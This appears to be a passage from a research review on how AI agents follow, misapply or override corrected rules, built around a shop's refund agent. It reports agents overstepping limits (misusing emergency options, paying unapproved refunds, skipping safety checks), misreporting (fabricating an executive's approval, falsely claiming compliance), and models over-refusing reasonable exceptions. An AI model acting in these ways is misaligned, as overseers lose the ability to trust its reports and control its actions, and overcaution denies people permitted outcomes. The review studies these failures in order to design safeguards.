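Tian and colleagues conclude that breaches become more common as the approved amount gets closer to the requested amount. That fits the Nemotron models, but both Qwen models did worst after an $8,000 approval, even though a $2,150 approval was closer to the $2,400 request. Perhaps those models treated approval of a larger sum as covering any smaller one. The approved amount should not have mattered, because every refund above $200 needed its own approval.

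Writing each item's status beside it (for example, whether a manager had approved that refund) removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. In the models where Tian and colleagues compared the two, it worked better than restating the rule. They treat this as a diagnosis rather than a remedy, because the status field gives the agent the answer. A harness with access to the status could also block the refund itself. Their remedy is to train the models to treat the two items separately.

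The agents mostly didn't appear to break the rule knowingly. When they had to write a verdict before acting, most of the models judged the restricted item to be allowed, although the restriction was still detectable in the internal state of the two models examined. Some agents then described the breach as authorised. One Qwen3.5-9B agent's closing summary reported "2 large refunds over $200 that had manager approval", one for $2,150 and one for $2,400. When an ordinary item came earlier in the queue, the same model noticed that the $2,400 refund lacked approval and asked whether to escalate it. If the harness had logged the first agent's summary, the next agent would have read that a manager approved both refunds.

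It is unclear whether a past decision influences an agent more when the agent made it itself. When Tian and colleagues rewrote the history so that a third party had handled the similar earlier case, most of the effect disappeared in six of seven models, but the benefit did not carry over to a new kind of task. By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that past cases had about the same influence whether they appeared as a user's message, the model's own message or the result of a database search.

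### How stored errors spread

If an agent follows its log and adds new decisions to that log, one mistake can lead to others. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call the underlying tendency experience-following. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not the stored output was good.

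Three agents, run mostly on GPT-4o-mini, each attempted between 1,000 and 2,500 tasks. They started with the same stored examples and differed in what they added. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health-record questions | Driving | Network intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every completed task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
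| Tasks that a model judged successful | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and the difference was clear in two of the three tasks. In the driving task, the researchers also replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and the agent immediately did better. For the agent that stored everything, the gap between its results with its own outputs and with the correct ones widened during the run, as we would expect if errors were accumulating.

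The last row represents a human reviewer who is never wrong, so it is an upper limit on what careful selection could achieve. Refund decisions have no known correct answers to check against. But Xiong and colleagues point out in the 2026 version of the paper that the success or failure of later tasks can show which stored cases are poor guides. In the shop, the owner's reversals and customers' complaints could provide similar evidence. Whoever or whatever judges the records must be reliable. When a model decided which records had been unhelpful and deleted them, accuracy on network intrusions fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

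Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent that stores lessons instead of cases can relearn a faulty lesson after it is deleted. The agent acts on the lesson, the harness records the action, and after the deletion the agent infers the same lesson from the record. They call this error reproduction. Their alternative is to keep the records of what happened, write new guidance for each task when it seems useful, and discard that guidance afterwards.

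This method succeeded on an average of 59.9% of tasks over nine combinations of model and benchmark. An agent that stored only records averaged 53.5%, one that stored only lessons 49.0%, and one that stored both 49.3%. In a closer comparison, agents wrote guidance for the current task and either discarded or kept it. Discarding it raised success by 3 to 28 percentage points in the four combinations tested.

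These results favour storing cases over storing lessons, but they don't show that errors pass from one lesson to later ones. The direct evidence is that lessons derived, directly or indirectly, from a flagged lesson were more often flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points in one setting. But a flag meant only that agents did worse on tasks where they had retrieved the lesson, and those tasks may have been harder. In a small controlled test with 30 tasks, agents succeeded 23% of the time without stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones, so agents with wrong skills succeeded on about one task fewer than agents with none.

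Agents also tend to record lessons more broadly than users stated them. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had Claude models do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, for users who objected when asked for confirmation. The models then wrote notes for future sessions. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the notes contained a standing rule, and 93% of the 599 notes rated for scope were broader than what the user had said.

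With these notes loaded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions, such as sending a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account, in 35% to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks. Without memory, they did so less than 1% of the time. Some of the users' remarks, such as "you don't need to keep asking me", sound general, so the agents weren't entirely to blame for writing a general rule. But they also skipped safety checks they could have run without asking anyone, even though no user had suggested skipping them.

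Giving the same models the raw transcript instead of a note helped only partly, and they still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of tasks. Even a complete record of a case evidently doesn't stop an agent from applying the decision too widely, so the entry has to state the decision's limits.

### What an entry needs

Each entry in the refund agent's log should record the facts, the rule applied, the decision, the fact that decided the case, the decision's status, and who made the decision. The table shows three entries. The no-refund rule dates from 12 January.

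| | 9 January | 20 January | 27 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Opened game; customer didn't like it | Opened game; customer didn't like it; regular customer | Downloaded game; key activated; no fault reported |
| Rule applied | None | No refunds on opened software | No refunds on opened software |
| Decision | Refund | Refund | Refuse |
| Decisive fact | None recorded | The owner approved this order | The customer had activated the key |
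| Status | Superseded on 12 January | Single approval, for this order only | In force for all activated downloads |
| Who decided | Agent | Owner | Owner |

If each entry had only the first and third rows, the log would show two refunds and one refusal, and an agent that copied the outcome of the most similar case would refund the next opened game. The decisive fact shows why the refund on 20 January doesn't apply to the next customer, whose order lacks the owner's approval. The status records the limits that the agents in *The Memory Trap* left out of their notes. Recording who decided distinguishes the owner's rulings from the agent's own habits, and recording the rule lets the harness find every entry that needs review when the rule changes.

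The harness should fill in as much of this as it can from the payment record and the owner's messages, because an agent's account of who approved what is unreliable. The Qwen agent's summary of its two large refunds is an example.

Nobody has tested entries of this kind as a whole. The status field has the strongest evidence, but Tian and colleagues wrote the status beside both the restricted item and the look-alike. Labelling only the past cases might help much less, so the harness should also state the status of the current request, for example "opened: yes; fault reported: no; owner's approval for this order: none".

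The agent also doesn't need to read the whole log. Of the three entries, only the one from 27 January answers a question that the rule leaves open. The other two help the owner review what happened, but to the agent they are examples of paying out. When the rule already settles a request, it is probably safest to show the agent no precedents. When it doesn't, the harness could follow Chen and Zhang by showing the model the owner's rulings one at a time and asking only whether the decisive fact is present in the new case.

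### Are like cases treated alike?

An agent can copy a past outcome without treating like cases alike. Justice Marshall's opinion in the grain-inspection case implies that two cases are alike when they match in the respects that the rule makes relevant. A $2,150 refund with a manager's approval and a $2,400 refund without it are similar in amount, but they differ in approval, the one respect that matters. The agent that paid both repeated its action but did not apply the rule consistently.

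An agent that refuses everyone matches a log of refusals perfectly, so measuring how often an agent's decisions match its log would not detect this problem.

The experiments suggest three better measurements. First, the owner, or whoever tests the agent for her, can reverse the logged decisions and change nothing else. If the rule settles the request, the agent's answer should stay the same. Second, she can use pairs of requests that differ only in the decisive fact to check whether the answer changes when it should. Third, she can place one approved exception early in a session and compare what follows with a session that has an ordinary case in the same place. This measures Δ for her own agent and rule.

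An agent that fails the first or third of these is answering from the log when it should follow the rule. The owner would then do better to use the log herself to improve the rule. After refusing two or three activated downloads, she knows what the rule should have said, and she can add "a download counts as opened once the customer has activated the key" to the registry, where the harness can check it.

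## How should an agent depart from a rule that does not fit the case?

The owner can keep improving her registry, but customers will still bring cases she did not foresee. Suppose a man orders a racing game and finds the disc for a chess game in the box. He had to open the box to find out, so he is asking for a refund on opened software. The disc works, so it is unclear whether the mistake counts as a fault. The agent refunds him.

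The payment record would look the same whichever of four things the agent had done.

| Act | What the log might contain | Who may do it | What the next such customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that the rule does not cover the case | "Software that the shop sent by mistake does not count as opened" | The agent, if it reports the reading so that the owner can reject it | A refund, on the same reading |
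| Making a one-time exception | "The rule covers this order, but the owner approved a refund" | The owner, or someone she has authorised | A new question to the owner |
| Replacing the rule | "From today, the owner allows refunds for packing errors" | The owner, though the agent may suggest it | A refund, under the new rule |
| Breaking the rule | Nothing, or a reason that nobody with authority accepted | Nobody | Anything |

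A breach is most easily mistaken for an interpretation of the rule, because a model can usually find some reading that permits what it is about to do. One check is to have the agent write its reading as a general statement. The statement about software sent by mistake interprets the word "opened" and commits the agent to treating every later packing error the same way. "This customer has waited long enough" doesn't interpret any term in the rule, so it can only be an argument for an exception. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a model specification with similar instructions. The model must not redefine a rule's terms to conclude that the rule doesn't apply, or accept that breaking it "just this once" is harmless. It should report such arguments to the people in charge if it can.

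Who may grant an exception depends on whom the rule protects. The refund rule protects the owner's money, so she can waive it, but she can't waive a law. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with a state environmental regulation in their instructions. When the instructions also contained a manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier, the models never complied with the regulation in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. These were breaches despite the manager's permission, because a manager can't suspend a state regulation.

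### The override procedure

Models can also be too strict. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 language models ten scenarios, each with a policy and a case that went against it. In one scenario, a company accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. Among the people, 72.7% would have accepted the return, while the models mostly refused. People also considered how far a case strayed from the policy. Most would refuse a delivery 15 miles outside the delivery area but allow one 0.01 miles outside it, whereas models tended to refuse both.

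The study allowed only yes or no answers. An agent without the authority to make exceptions should not accept the torn shirt just because most people would. It should ask, and an override procedure gives it a way to do so. The example in the table is a customer who writes that her opened game freezes on level three.

| Step | In the shop |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the rule | No refunds on opened software; ask the owner about faults (12 January) |
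| 2. State the fact that makes the case different, and its source | The customer says the game freezes; nobody has confirmed it |
| 3. Ask someone with authority | The agent sends the owner the order, the price and the customer's own words, and tells the customer that it is waiting for an answer |
| 4. Record the answer and the reason before acting | The harness copies the owner's reply from her own channel: "Refund her, we've had bad discs from that batch" |
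| 5. Limit the exception | This order, £40, until Friday |
| 6. Leave the rule in force | The registry entry stays as it was |

The owner wrote "if the customer says it was faulty", so the customer's claim is enough to start the procedure, but not to finish it. The agent should pass the claim on as unverified and add any relevant records, such as other complaints about the same game.

The limits in step 5 prevent several errors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software carries out, so the approval should name the order and the amount. An approval can also carry over to the next decision, as Tian and colleagues found with large refunds.

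Agents by design look for another route when someone denies them permission, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out. If the owner refuses the refund, the agent might offer a £40 voucher instead. The harness should therefore record the result she refused (any compensation for this order) as well as the tool call.

If a third customer reports the same fault, the agent can suggest that the owner replace the rule for that batch. Until she does, it keeps asking.

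### When nobody answers

If the owner is on a ten-hour flight, the agent should leave the refund undecided. It can tell the customer when to expect an answer, or ask a deputy if the owner has named one, but experiments suggest that many agents would do neither.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace tasks in which an agent cannot finish the job without breaking a rule, such as one that requires two signatures on a payment. The people who could approve an exception are away and the agent cannot message them, so the only correct response is to stop and report. In many tasks, the software also offers an emergency option that skips the approval. The agent must type a reason to use it, and a company document allows it only in circumstances that don't hold in the task.

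Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models and no proprietary ones. On average, agents broke 32.2% of rules that appeared in a company document, but only 4.7% when the user stated the same rules in the request. When the harness told agents to finish the task and sent them back to work whenever they stopped, the rates rose to 43.6% for rules in a document and 8.5% for rules in the request. With the rule in a document and this pressure to continue, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

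Very few of these breaches happened because the agent didn't know the rule. In 98.3% of the cases where an agent under pressure broke a document rule, the rule had appeared on its screen before the agent first used a work tool. A second model classified 63 of the 178 breaches that agents committed only under pressure as uses of an emergency option.

In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to release a research grant that lacked a signature. It tried to sign as someone else, failed, and correctly reported that the payment was waiting. After the harness had sent it back to work twice, it noted that the emergency option was for payments that a bank had returned, but used it anyway. In its final report, it said it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the rule in the request, the same model left the grant unpaid through six reminders. In another run, Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval that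 the chief financial officer had never given, and relied on it to submit a regulatory return.

Having to type a reason evidently didn't stop these agents. In the shop, only a reply from the owner's own account should release the payment, not anything the agent writes. The harness should also count "waiting for the owner" as an acceptable stopping point. Otherwise, a program that keeps telling the agent to finish will undermine the procedure. Stating the refund rule in each job's instructions would probably help too, since agents followed rules there far more often than rules in a document.

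### Should the agent know why the rule exists?

Suppose the owner made her rule because suppliers won't take back opened copies. An agent that knows this can see that the man with the chess disc may be a special case, because a supplier might well take back a copy it packed wrongly. But the agent might also guess that a supplier would accept some other opened copy, and refund it without asking.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor report something like this second effect. When they added a one-sentence justification to each rule in their registry, compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model they tried, though they give no figures for the change. They attribute this to models evaluating a rule when given a reason for it, and sometimes deciding to override it. Their benchmark is also much better at detecting the harm of giving reasons than the benefit. Only three of its 71 scenarios concern exceptions,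 and an agent with no memory passes two of them. In the rest, an agent could gain little from knowing when to depart from a rule.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued for letting their models use judgement. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, says clear rules are predictable and easy to evaluate. But it warns that they "fail to anticipate every situation", in a passage quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that its models should follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions from those with more authority. A model can hardly follow the spirit of a rule without some idea of its purpose. OpenAI still limits the model's judgement with a small set of hard rules that nobody can override, alongside a larger set of defaults.

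These are arguments about design. The experiments on reasons mostly involve training, and they measure different things.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in staged dilemmas where it could reach its goal through misconduct such as blackmail. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%, but when the examples also contained reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got much the same improvement by training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, although these looked quite unlike the test. This is good evidence that explained behaviour can carry over to new situations. However, the 3% comes from the best of several methods of generating the examples, and that method may have improved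 them in other respects too. The test also measured serious misconduct, not whether an agent handles routine tasks such as refunds correctly.

DiSorbo and colleagues come closer to the owner's problem because they measured exceptions. They trained two models on people's decisions in their scenarios, either as yes-or-no answers alone or with explanations, and compared the models' refusal rates with people's. GPT-4o's rates differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points before training, 29.3 after training on answers alone and 15.9 after training on explanations, even though it saw only 50 explanations per scenario compared with 303 answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with answers alone, differing by 16.2 points compared with 21.9 after training on explanations. After training on explanations from one scenario, both models also moved closer to people's decisions in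 the other scenarios.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b on three versions of a constitution that had the same five rules but differed in the reasons given for them. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and one derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favour America. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking rules. Afterwards, the three models gave harmful answers about equally often and were about equally likely to argue that the rule against harm didn't apply. This is a cleaner comparison than the others, but each constitution had only one training run, and a better reason might have worked better, since American interests are a strange reason not to help with a crime.

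The kind of reason given for a rule also seems to matter. In the experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash always complied with a firmly worded regulation when its instructions mentioned no penalty. It complied 34% of the time when they mentioned an unlikely audit and a small fine, and always complied when the fine was large and likely. Five of the twelve models still complied every time with the small fine. A penalty gives the model a reason to obey, but also an amount to compare with what it would save by disobeying. If the refund agent is told "Opened copies cost me £30 each", it might make the same comparison whenever a customer seems worth more than £30.

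These findings don't directly contradict each other. Vahdat and Vaezipoor put reasons in the context and measured obedience, mostly in cases where obeying was right. Kutasov and colleagues put reasons in the training data and measured behavior in unfamiliar situations. Nobody has yet given an agent the same rule with and without its purpose and counted both the exceptions it wrongly made and the cases deserving an exception that it failed to raise.

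Until someone does, the owner could reasonably include the rule's purpose but let the agent use it only to decide when to ask. The harness would still block the refund until she answered. If the purpose misled the agent, she would have to answer an unnecessary question, but the shop wouldn't lose the money.

### Too many questions

An agent that asks its owner about everything can exhaust their attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that asks a person five questions with one that asks hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is tired and used to clicking "approve", so they approve a dangerous one too.

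This could happen in the shop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten customers in a month make false claims about faults. One agent asks the owner about 20 orders, including eight of the ten. The owner reads each request carefully enough to catch 90% of the false claims, so she stops about seven. Another agent asks about 300 orders, including all ten, but with that many requests to read she catches only half of the false claims and stops five.

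There is evidence that people respond this way. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites 2010 research which found that people habitually accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes practitioners who became less careful over time and sometimes skipped the review when they were busy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do.

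Products offer only partial solutions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it reviewed relied heavily on repeated approval, and that the main alternative was often an automatic reviewer that users had little control over. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code asks for permission 84% less often when it can act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where mistakes do limited damage. A sandbox can't contain a mistaken refund, because the money leaves the shop.

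The owner can instead decide some kinds of case in advance. If she lets the agent refund any reported fault on a game under £15, those refunds no longer need an exception. She loses some money to false claims. A permission she sets now may not suit later circumstances, a problem that *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also raises, so the permission should have an end date.

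Her approvals are also poor evidence of what she wants. If she has approved 50 refunds in a row, she may favour a more generous policy, or she may have stopped reading the requests. The harness should prompt her to decide whether to change the rule, and should never infer a new rule from her approvals.

### Urgent cases

An agent facing a deadline has more to lose by waiting for an answer. Okamoto and colleagues tried nine kinds of pressure on their purchasing assistants, and urgency was the most effective at getting them to break the rules. With a neutrally worded regulation and a small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when an employee mentioned a deadline. Adding an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100% compliance, but the other models ranged from 0% to 45%.

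The researchers call this a universal vulnerability, but their set-up made urgency unusually persuasive. The certified suppliers took seven or eight days to deliver and the others two or three, so obeying the regulation could have meant missing the deadline. Even so, the deadline gave neither the employee nor the agent authority to set the regulation aside. The agent should have explained the conflict and passed it to someone who could resolve it. Okamoto and colleagues likewise recommend sending rushed requests to human reviewers.

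In the shop, if a customer needs his money by five o'clock, the agent has a reason to contact the deputy sooner. If some cases can't wait, the owner should define an emergency power beforehand, with a spending limit and conditions that the harness can check. The misuse of emergency options in Unfinished-Bench shows why the agent shouldn't decide whether those conditions hold.

An easier safeguard is to ask the agent to double-check a decision before acting on it. When asked to double-check, the purchasing assistants often corrected answers that had broken the regulation and kept 80% to 100% of those that had followed it. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, tended to do the opposite.

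### Does the procedure meet the legal tests?

No experiment seems to have tested a complete override procedure. Unfinished-Bench comes closest, but its agents had no way to ask anyone, so it can't show whether they would have asked or would have accepted a refusal. The case for the procedure rests on legal reasoning and evidence about its parts.

Agents often acknowledge the rule they are departing from without being prompted, which meets half of the test of open departure. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the assistants that Okamoto and colleagues studied mentioned the regulation their recommendation would break. But acknowledging a rule does not give an agent the authority to break it. Agents are also less open once they have acted. In Unfinished-Bench, the six models that broke rules most often disclosed the breach in their final report in 24 of 119 runs and falsely claimed compliance in 49.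 The owner therefore needs the harness's record of which rule blocked the payment and who approved its release.

The procedure is weakest on the test of exceptions, because it begins only if the agent notices that a case is unusual and raises it. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arrange medical care for patients. The agents opened the guidance on when to obtain consent in 76% of runs, but often acted without consent anyway. Runs in which they broke a rule tended to be longer, so they weren't saving effort. A harness can pause whenever a customer mentions a fault, but it has no trigger for a case that nobody foresaw, such as the chess disc. The owner can partly make up for this by reading a random sample of refusals, including those where the agent didn't ask her anything.

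The test of timely reasons is the easiest to meet, because the payment tool can be set to run only after the log contains a reason and an approval, each with a timestamp that the agent can't alter. The agent's reason may still have had little to do with its request for a refund. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points out that a plausible rationale need not identify what produced a decision. The owner's approval, however, was necessary for the payment to go through.

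## Can the correction be trained into the model instead?

The registry and the precedent log both add text to the model's context. That text can go missing, and the model can read it and still act against it. Training changes the model's weights, so the agent no longer depends on having the correction in its context. If training makes the refund agent refuse refunds on opened games, neither compaction nor a new session will undo that.

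The drawback is that nobody can read a rule in the weights, so the owner would have to test the agent on many cases to find out what it has learned. It is also harder to limit the rule to opened software, or to withdraw it in April.

These problems are most serious when a developer trains one particular correction into a model. The developer can instead train the model to keep to corrections in general and leave the specific rules in a written file. One round of training could then serve many shops, and each owner could still change her rules by editing her file.

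### Learning to judge each case separately

Tian and colleagues, who found that one correct approval can lead small agents to approve something forbidden, also developed a way to train the effect away. In their method, Paired Decision Distillation, a small agent (the student) learns from the decisions of a model that is barely affected (the teacher).

The researchers generated 384 queues of requests. Each contained a restricted item, such as a large refund that no manager had approved, and a look-alike that someone had cleared. The look-alike came first in some queues and second in others. Each queue also had a mirror, in which the restricted item's record showed that someone had lifted the restriction. An agent that always refuses large refunds gets the mirrors wrong, so an agent has to read each item's status to get both versions right.

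The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, worked through every queue and mirror once. The students learned from all of its decisions, including the wrong ones, so the researchers would have trained no students if the teacher had released more than 19 of the 384 restricted items.

Each student then learned to reproduce the teacher's replies at four turns of each conversation: its decisions on the look-alike, the restricted item and one ordinary item, and one turn where it moved on to the next item. Training minimised

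L = −Σ log p(teacher's reply | conversation so far)

summed over those four turns. Using every turn worked no better and took more than four times as long. The student's original weights stayed fixed. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can load with the model or remove.

On new queues of the same kinds, all eleven students had safe rates of at least 99.9% after a look-alike. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the worst affected model, went from 47.1% to 100%. In most students, the improvement carried over to timesheets and work orders, which were absent from the training data. The clear exception was Nemotron-Cascade-2, which kept about nine tenths of its precedent effect there.

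These students released the look-alikes at least as often as before, so they did not achieve their safe rates by refusing everything. Tian and colleagues also set a maximum acceptable loss on three standard benchmarks. All the students stayed within it on general knowledge and on answering harmless requests, but the results for following instructions were less clear. GLM-4.7-Flash lost about 4 points, and the true loss could be as high as 7.6, above the 5-point limit. A loss in instruction following matters for an agent that has to follow new corrections, and none of these checks tested whether a student would adapt to a rule changed after training.

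### Learning to keep notes up to date

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) measured the memory-update gap, which is the accuracy an agent loses when it answers from its own notes instead of the full conversation. The test used 78 questions about facts that people had updated, such as where a friend now lived. To make its notes, the agent read one session at a time, rewrote a note of at most 300 characters after each, and never saw the sessions again. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with the full conversation and 77% from its notes.

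With GPT-4.1-mini on 25 of the questions, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two sessions to 48. It stayed at 28% even when the notes could be 24 times longer.

Patel then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 2,000 invented histories in which a fact changed among irrelevant sessions. The model attempted each one several times, and training reinforced the attempts that ended with the current value. On the 78 real questions, its score rose from 9.0% to 16.7%.

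That increase, from 7 correct answers to 13, comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence that the skill can be trained. GPT-4.1-mini scored 57.7% under the same scoring without this training. Patel also tested facts rather than rules of conduct. An agent could correctly recall that the owner forbids refunds on opened games and still issue one.

### Learning to work from summaries

Developers can also include compaction in training. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, start from the idea that a good summary should leave the agent behaving as it would have with the full history. They measure the difference as

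distortion = Σ KL( p(next token | summary) ‖ p(next token | full history) )

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the sum covers what the agent writes between one compaction and the next. Training rewards summaries that cause little distortion. It also pushes the agent's later actions towards what the same model would have done with the full history, and it still rewards finishing the task.

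With a window of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B answered 62.8% of difficult research questions after this training, compared with 58.2% after training on task success alone. On software tasks it scored 51.1%, compared with 46.8%.

These scores measure only task success. The harness copied the original task prompt word for word after every compaction, so the experiment doesn't show whether summaries kept later instructions, which compaction often loses. In principle, the method should help with corrections. If the refund agent would refuse a refund with the full history but grants it with the summary, that counts as distortion. But this produces a training signal only if someone asks for such a refund before the next compaction. If the agent ignores the correction even with the full history, the method trains it to keep doing so.

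### Training in a single correction

A developer could use self-distillation to train the owner's rule into the model. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) explains that feedback in the context usually improves a model's answer, and that self-distillation trains the model to keep that improvement once the feedback is gone.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply this to what users write after an unsatisfactory reply. For each token of the original reply, they compare its probability with and without the user's later message:

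Aᵢ = log [ p(tokenᵢ | conversation, later message) / p(tokenᵢ | conversation) ]

Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. Suppose the refund agent would begin a refund with probability 0.9, but only 0.09 if it had seen the owner's correction. Then A is log(0.09/0.9), or about −2.3, and training makes the refund less likely next time, even without the correction in context.

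In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. The trained model also matched, and sometimes beat, the original model when the original had the user's preferences in its prompt. When the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the trained model soon reversed its behaviour.

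This suggests that training can narrow the access–compliance gap. But Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the replies. A preference for short answers also applies to every reply, so the model had no scope or exceptions to learn. Fifty interactions is also a lot, because an owner correcting a refund policy would lose money on the wrong refunds while the model was still learning.

### Whose reactions does the agent learn from?

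Most of the refund agent's messages come from customers, and a customer who gets an improper refund will probably thank it. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how such thanks can lead a model to train on its own failures. Small models worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge, a separate model, had accepted. In a customer-service simulation where customers couldn't see whether the agent had done the task, the judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the agent.

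In Kongsilp's shopping simulation, users did know the outcome. A judge that ignored polite but unclear reactions kept four of five runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks. Performance then declined, although the lessons stayed accurate, and by day 60 it was no better than when the model judged its own work.

Customers could also steer the training deliberately. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method doesn't distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model. To prevent this, a developer would have to train only on the owner's messages, which are much scarcer than customers' messages.

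### When the lesson is too broad

Training an agent only on corrections of cases it got wrong can teach it a different rule from the intended one. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) describes a model that was asked to count the elements up to a limit and wrongly left out the one equal to the limit. Every correction added that element. The model then began to count one too many in lists that had no such element, where its old method had worked. In one run, the share of these new errors rose from 7% to 46%.

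The refund agent could similarly learn to refuse every refund, so its training examples should include sealed games, opened headphones and customers with scratched discs. Two other experiments support this. When Tian and colleagues left the cleared look-alikes out of training, one student's safe rate was 42.1%, compared with 81.8% with no training. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for general improvements and another for changes that apply only in some cases. Without examples where the right choice was to change nothing, the system's score for following instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

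Li and colleagues also show that most feedback does not justify a general change. Their model split real users' feedback into separate points and classed 19% of them as requirements for any good answer and 43% as conditional preferences. The remaining 38% gave the model nothing reliable to learn.

Trained behaviour can also spread to other settings. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models to show behaviours such as mentioning goblins, each under one system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context). Behaviour trained under an ordinary prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", tended to appear under other prompts, while behaviour trained under more unusual prompts tended not to. The paper also introduces a training penalty that limits this spread. But confining a behaviour to the shop's prompt wouldn't stop it from spreading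 between opened and sealed games, because the agent handles both under that prompt.

### Forgetting and relapse

Later training can weaken earlier lessons. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports on a model that learned six sets of 500 facts in sequence. After the five updates that followed the first set, the model retained 19.3% of its original recall of that set. When half of each update's material came from earlier sets, it retained 84.8% but learned some of the new sets less well.

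Learning a new preference doesn't always make a model forget earlier ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues introduced three compatible preferences over 1,500 interactions, and the earlier ones stayed strong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that this kind of training caused less forgetting than fine-tuning a model on answers it had written with the feedback in view. It also balanced new learning against forgetting better than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. However, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) calls the training signal "powerful yet fragile".

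A correction can also disappear when somebody trains the model for an unrelated purpose. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) altered particular facts in models by changing selected weights, a method called model editing, and then fine-tuned the models on other material. In one of the worst cases, the success rate of 1,000 edits fell from 93% to 50%, though some combinations of model and method lost almost nothing. The study edited facts in older models, so its figures may not apply to rules of conduct. The owner should still retest her rule whenever anyone retrains the model.

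### Withdrawing a trained rule

In April the owner starts accepting returns of opened software within fourteen days. If the January rule was trained into the weights, putting the new rule in the prompt may not override it. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests and then instructed it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of them, compared with none before the training.

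Deleting the old correction from the training data and retraining may not restore the earlier behaviour either. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), researchers tried to remove one user's corrections from a robot that learned continuously. They retrained it in two ways that did not replay the remaining sessions in their original order. Neither helped, because what the robot had learned depended on which sessions came last.

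A removable adapter makes this easier, because the developer can unload it to remove the refund rule. But if the adapter contains 50 corrections, unloading it removes the other 49 too.

### Compared with a registry

| | Rule in a registry | Rule in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per shop | Some extra text in each model call, and upkeep of the entries | A separate adapter, training examples and a new round of tests |
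| Speed of change | The next model call | After collecting examples, training and testing |
| Reversal | Edit or delete the entry | Retrain, or unload the adapter with everything in it |
| Inspection | Read the entry | Test many cases |
| After compaction or in a new session | The harness must supply the rule again | The rule is still there |
| With a new base model | The same text works, though compliance may differ | Usually needs new training |

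Training can take little compute. Tian and colleagues trained their smaller student models in under an hour on one graphics card, and the largest in about a day. Checking the result may take more work than training. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that every weight update needs new evaluation and safety testing. The agent in that study kept its weights fixed and stored what it learned in an external memory. With corrections after each task, its success rate was 2.6 times that of an agent that could only search fixed documents.

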